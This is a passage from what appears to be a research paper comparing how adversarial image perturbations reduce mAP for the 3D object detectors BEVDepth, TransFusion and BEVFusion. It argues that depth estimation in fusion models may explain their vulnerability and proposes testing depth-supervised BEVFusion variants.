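| BEVDepth | 0 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 23.8 |
| BEVDepth | 1 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| BEVDepth | 8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

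TransFusion's error terms barely change at any budget, so the boxes that still match an object are about as well placed, sized and oriented as before, as one would expect if LiDAR fixes their positions. Its mAP still falls by 28% at ε = 1 and by 58% at ε = 8, so the attack must be lowering the scores of correct boxes, changing their classes or adding false ones. An image attack can therefore seriously damage a detector whose distances it cannot corrupt, and a camera detector with perfectly stable depth would presumably be vulnerable in the same way.

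BEVFusion loses far more performance under attack than TransFusion, and its depth branch may be the reason. BEVFusion receives LiDAR data but still uses estimated depth to place its camera features on the BEV map. TransFusion has no such step and makes its first proposals from LiDAR features alone.

However, the two detectors also differ in other ways. BEVFusion merges camera and LiDAR features before it proposes any objects, so corrupted image features affect it from the start, regardless of where the depth branch places them. Zhu and colleagues attribute its larger losses to this greater reliance on images. When they perturbed only the LiDAR points, BEVFusion was the more robust of the two, which fits their explanation. BEVFusion also has a BEV grid that an attack can fill with false activations. Gunn and colleagues removed its depth estimates without lowering its mAP on clean images.

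Gunn and colleagues also trained versions of BEVFusion that would make a better test. With the depth supervision weight set to 0, the relative depth error was 2.83 and mAP was 68.4. With a weight of 1, the error fell to 0.22 and mAP was almost unchanged at 68.1. These two versions and the one without depth estimates have nearly the same detection accuracy before an attack and differ mainly in how they place camera features. Attacking their camera images with the same budget would show whether having a depth branch, or having an accurate one, changes how much detection accuracy a fusion detector loses.
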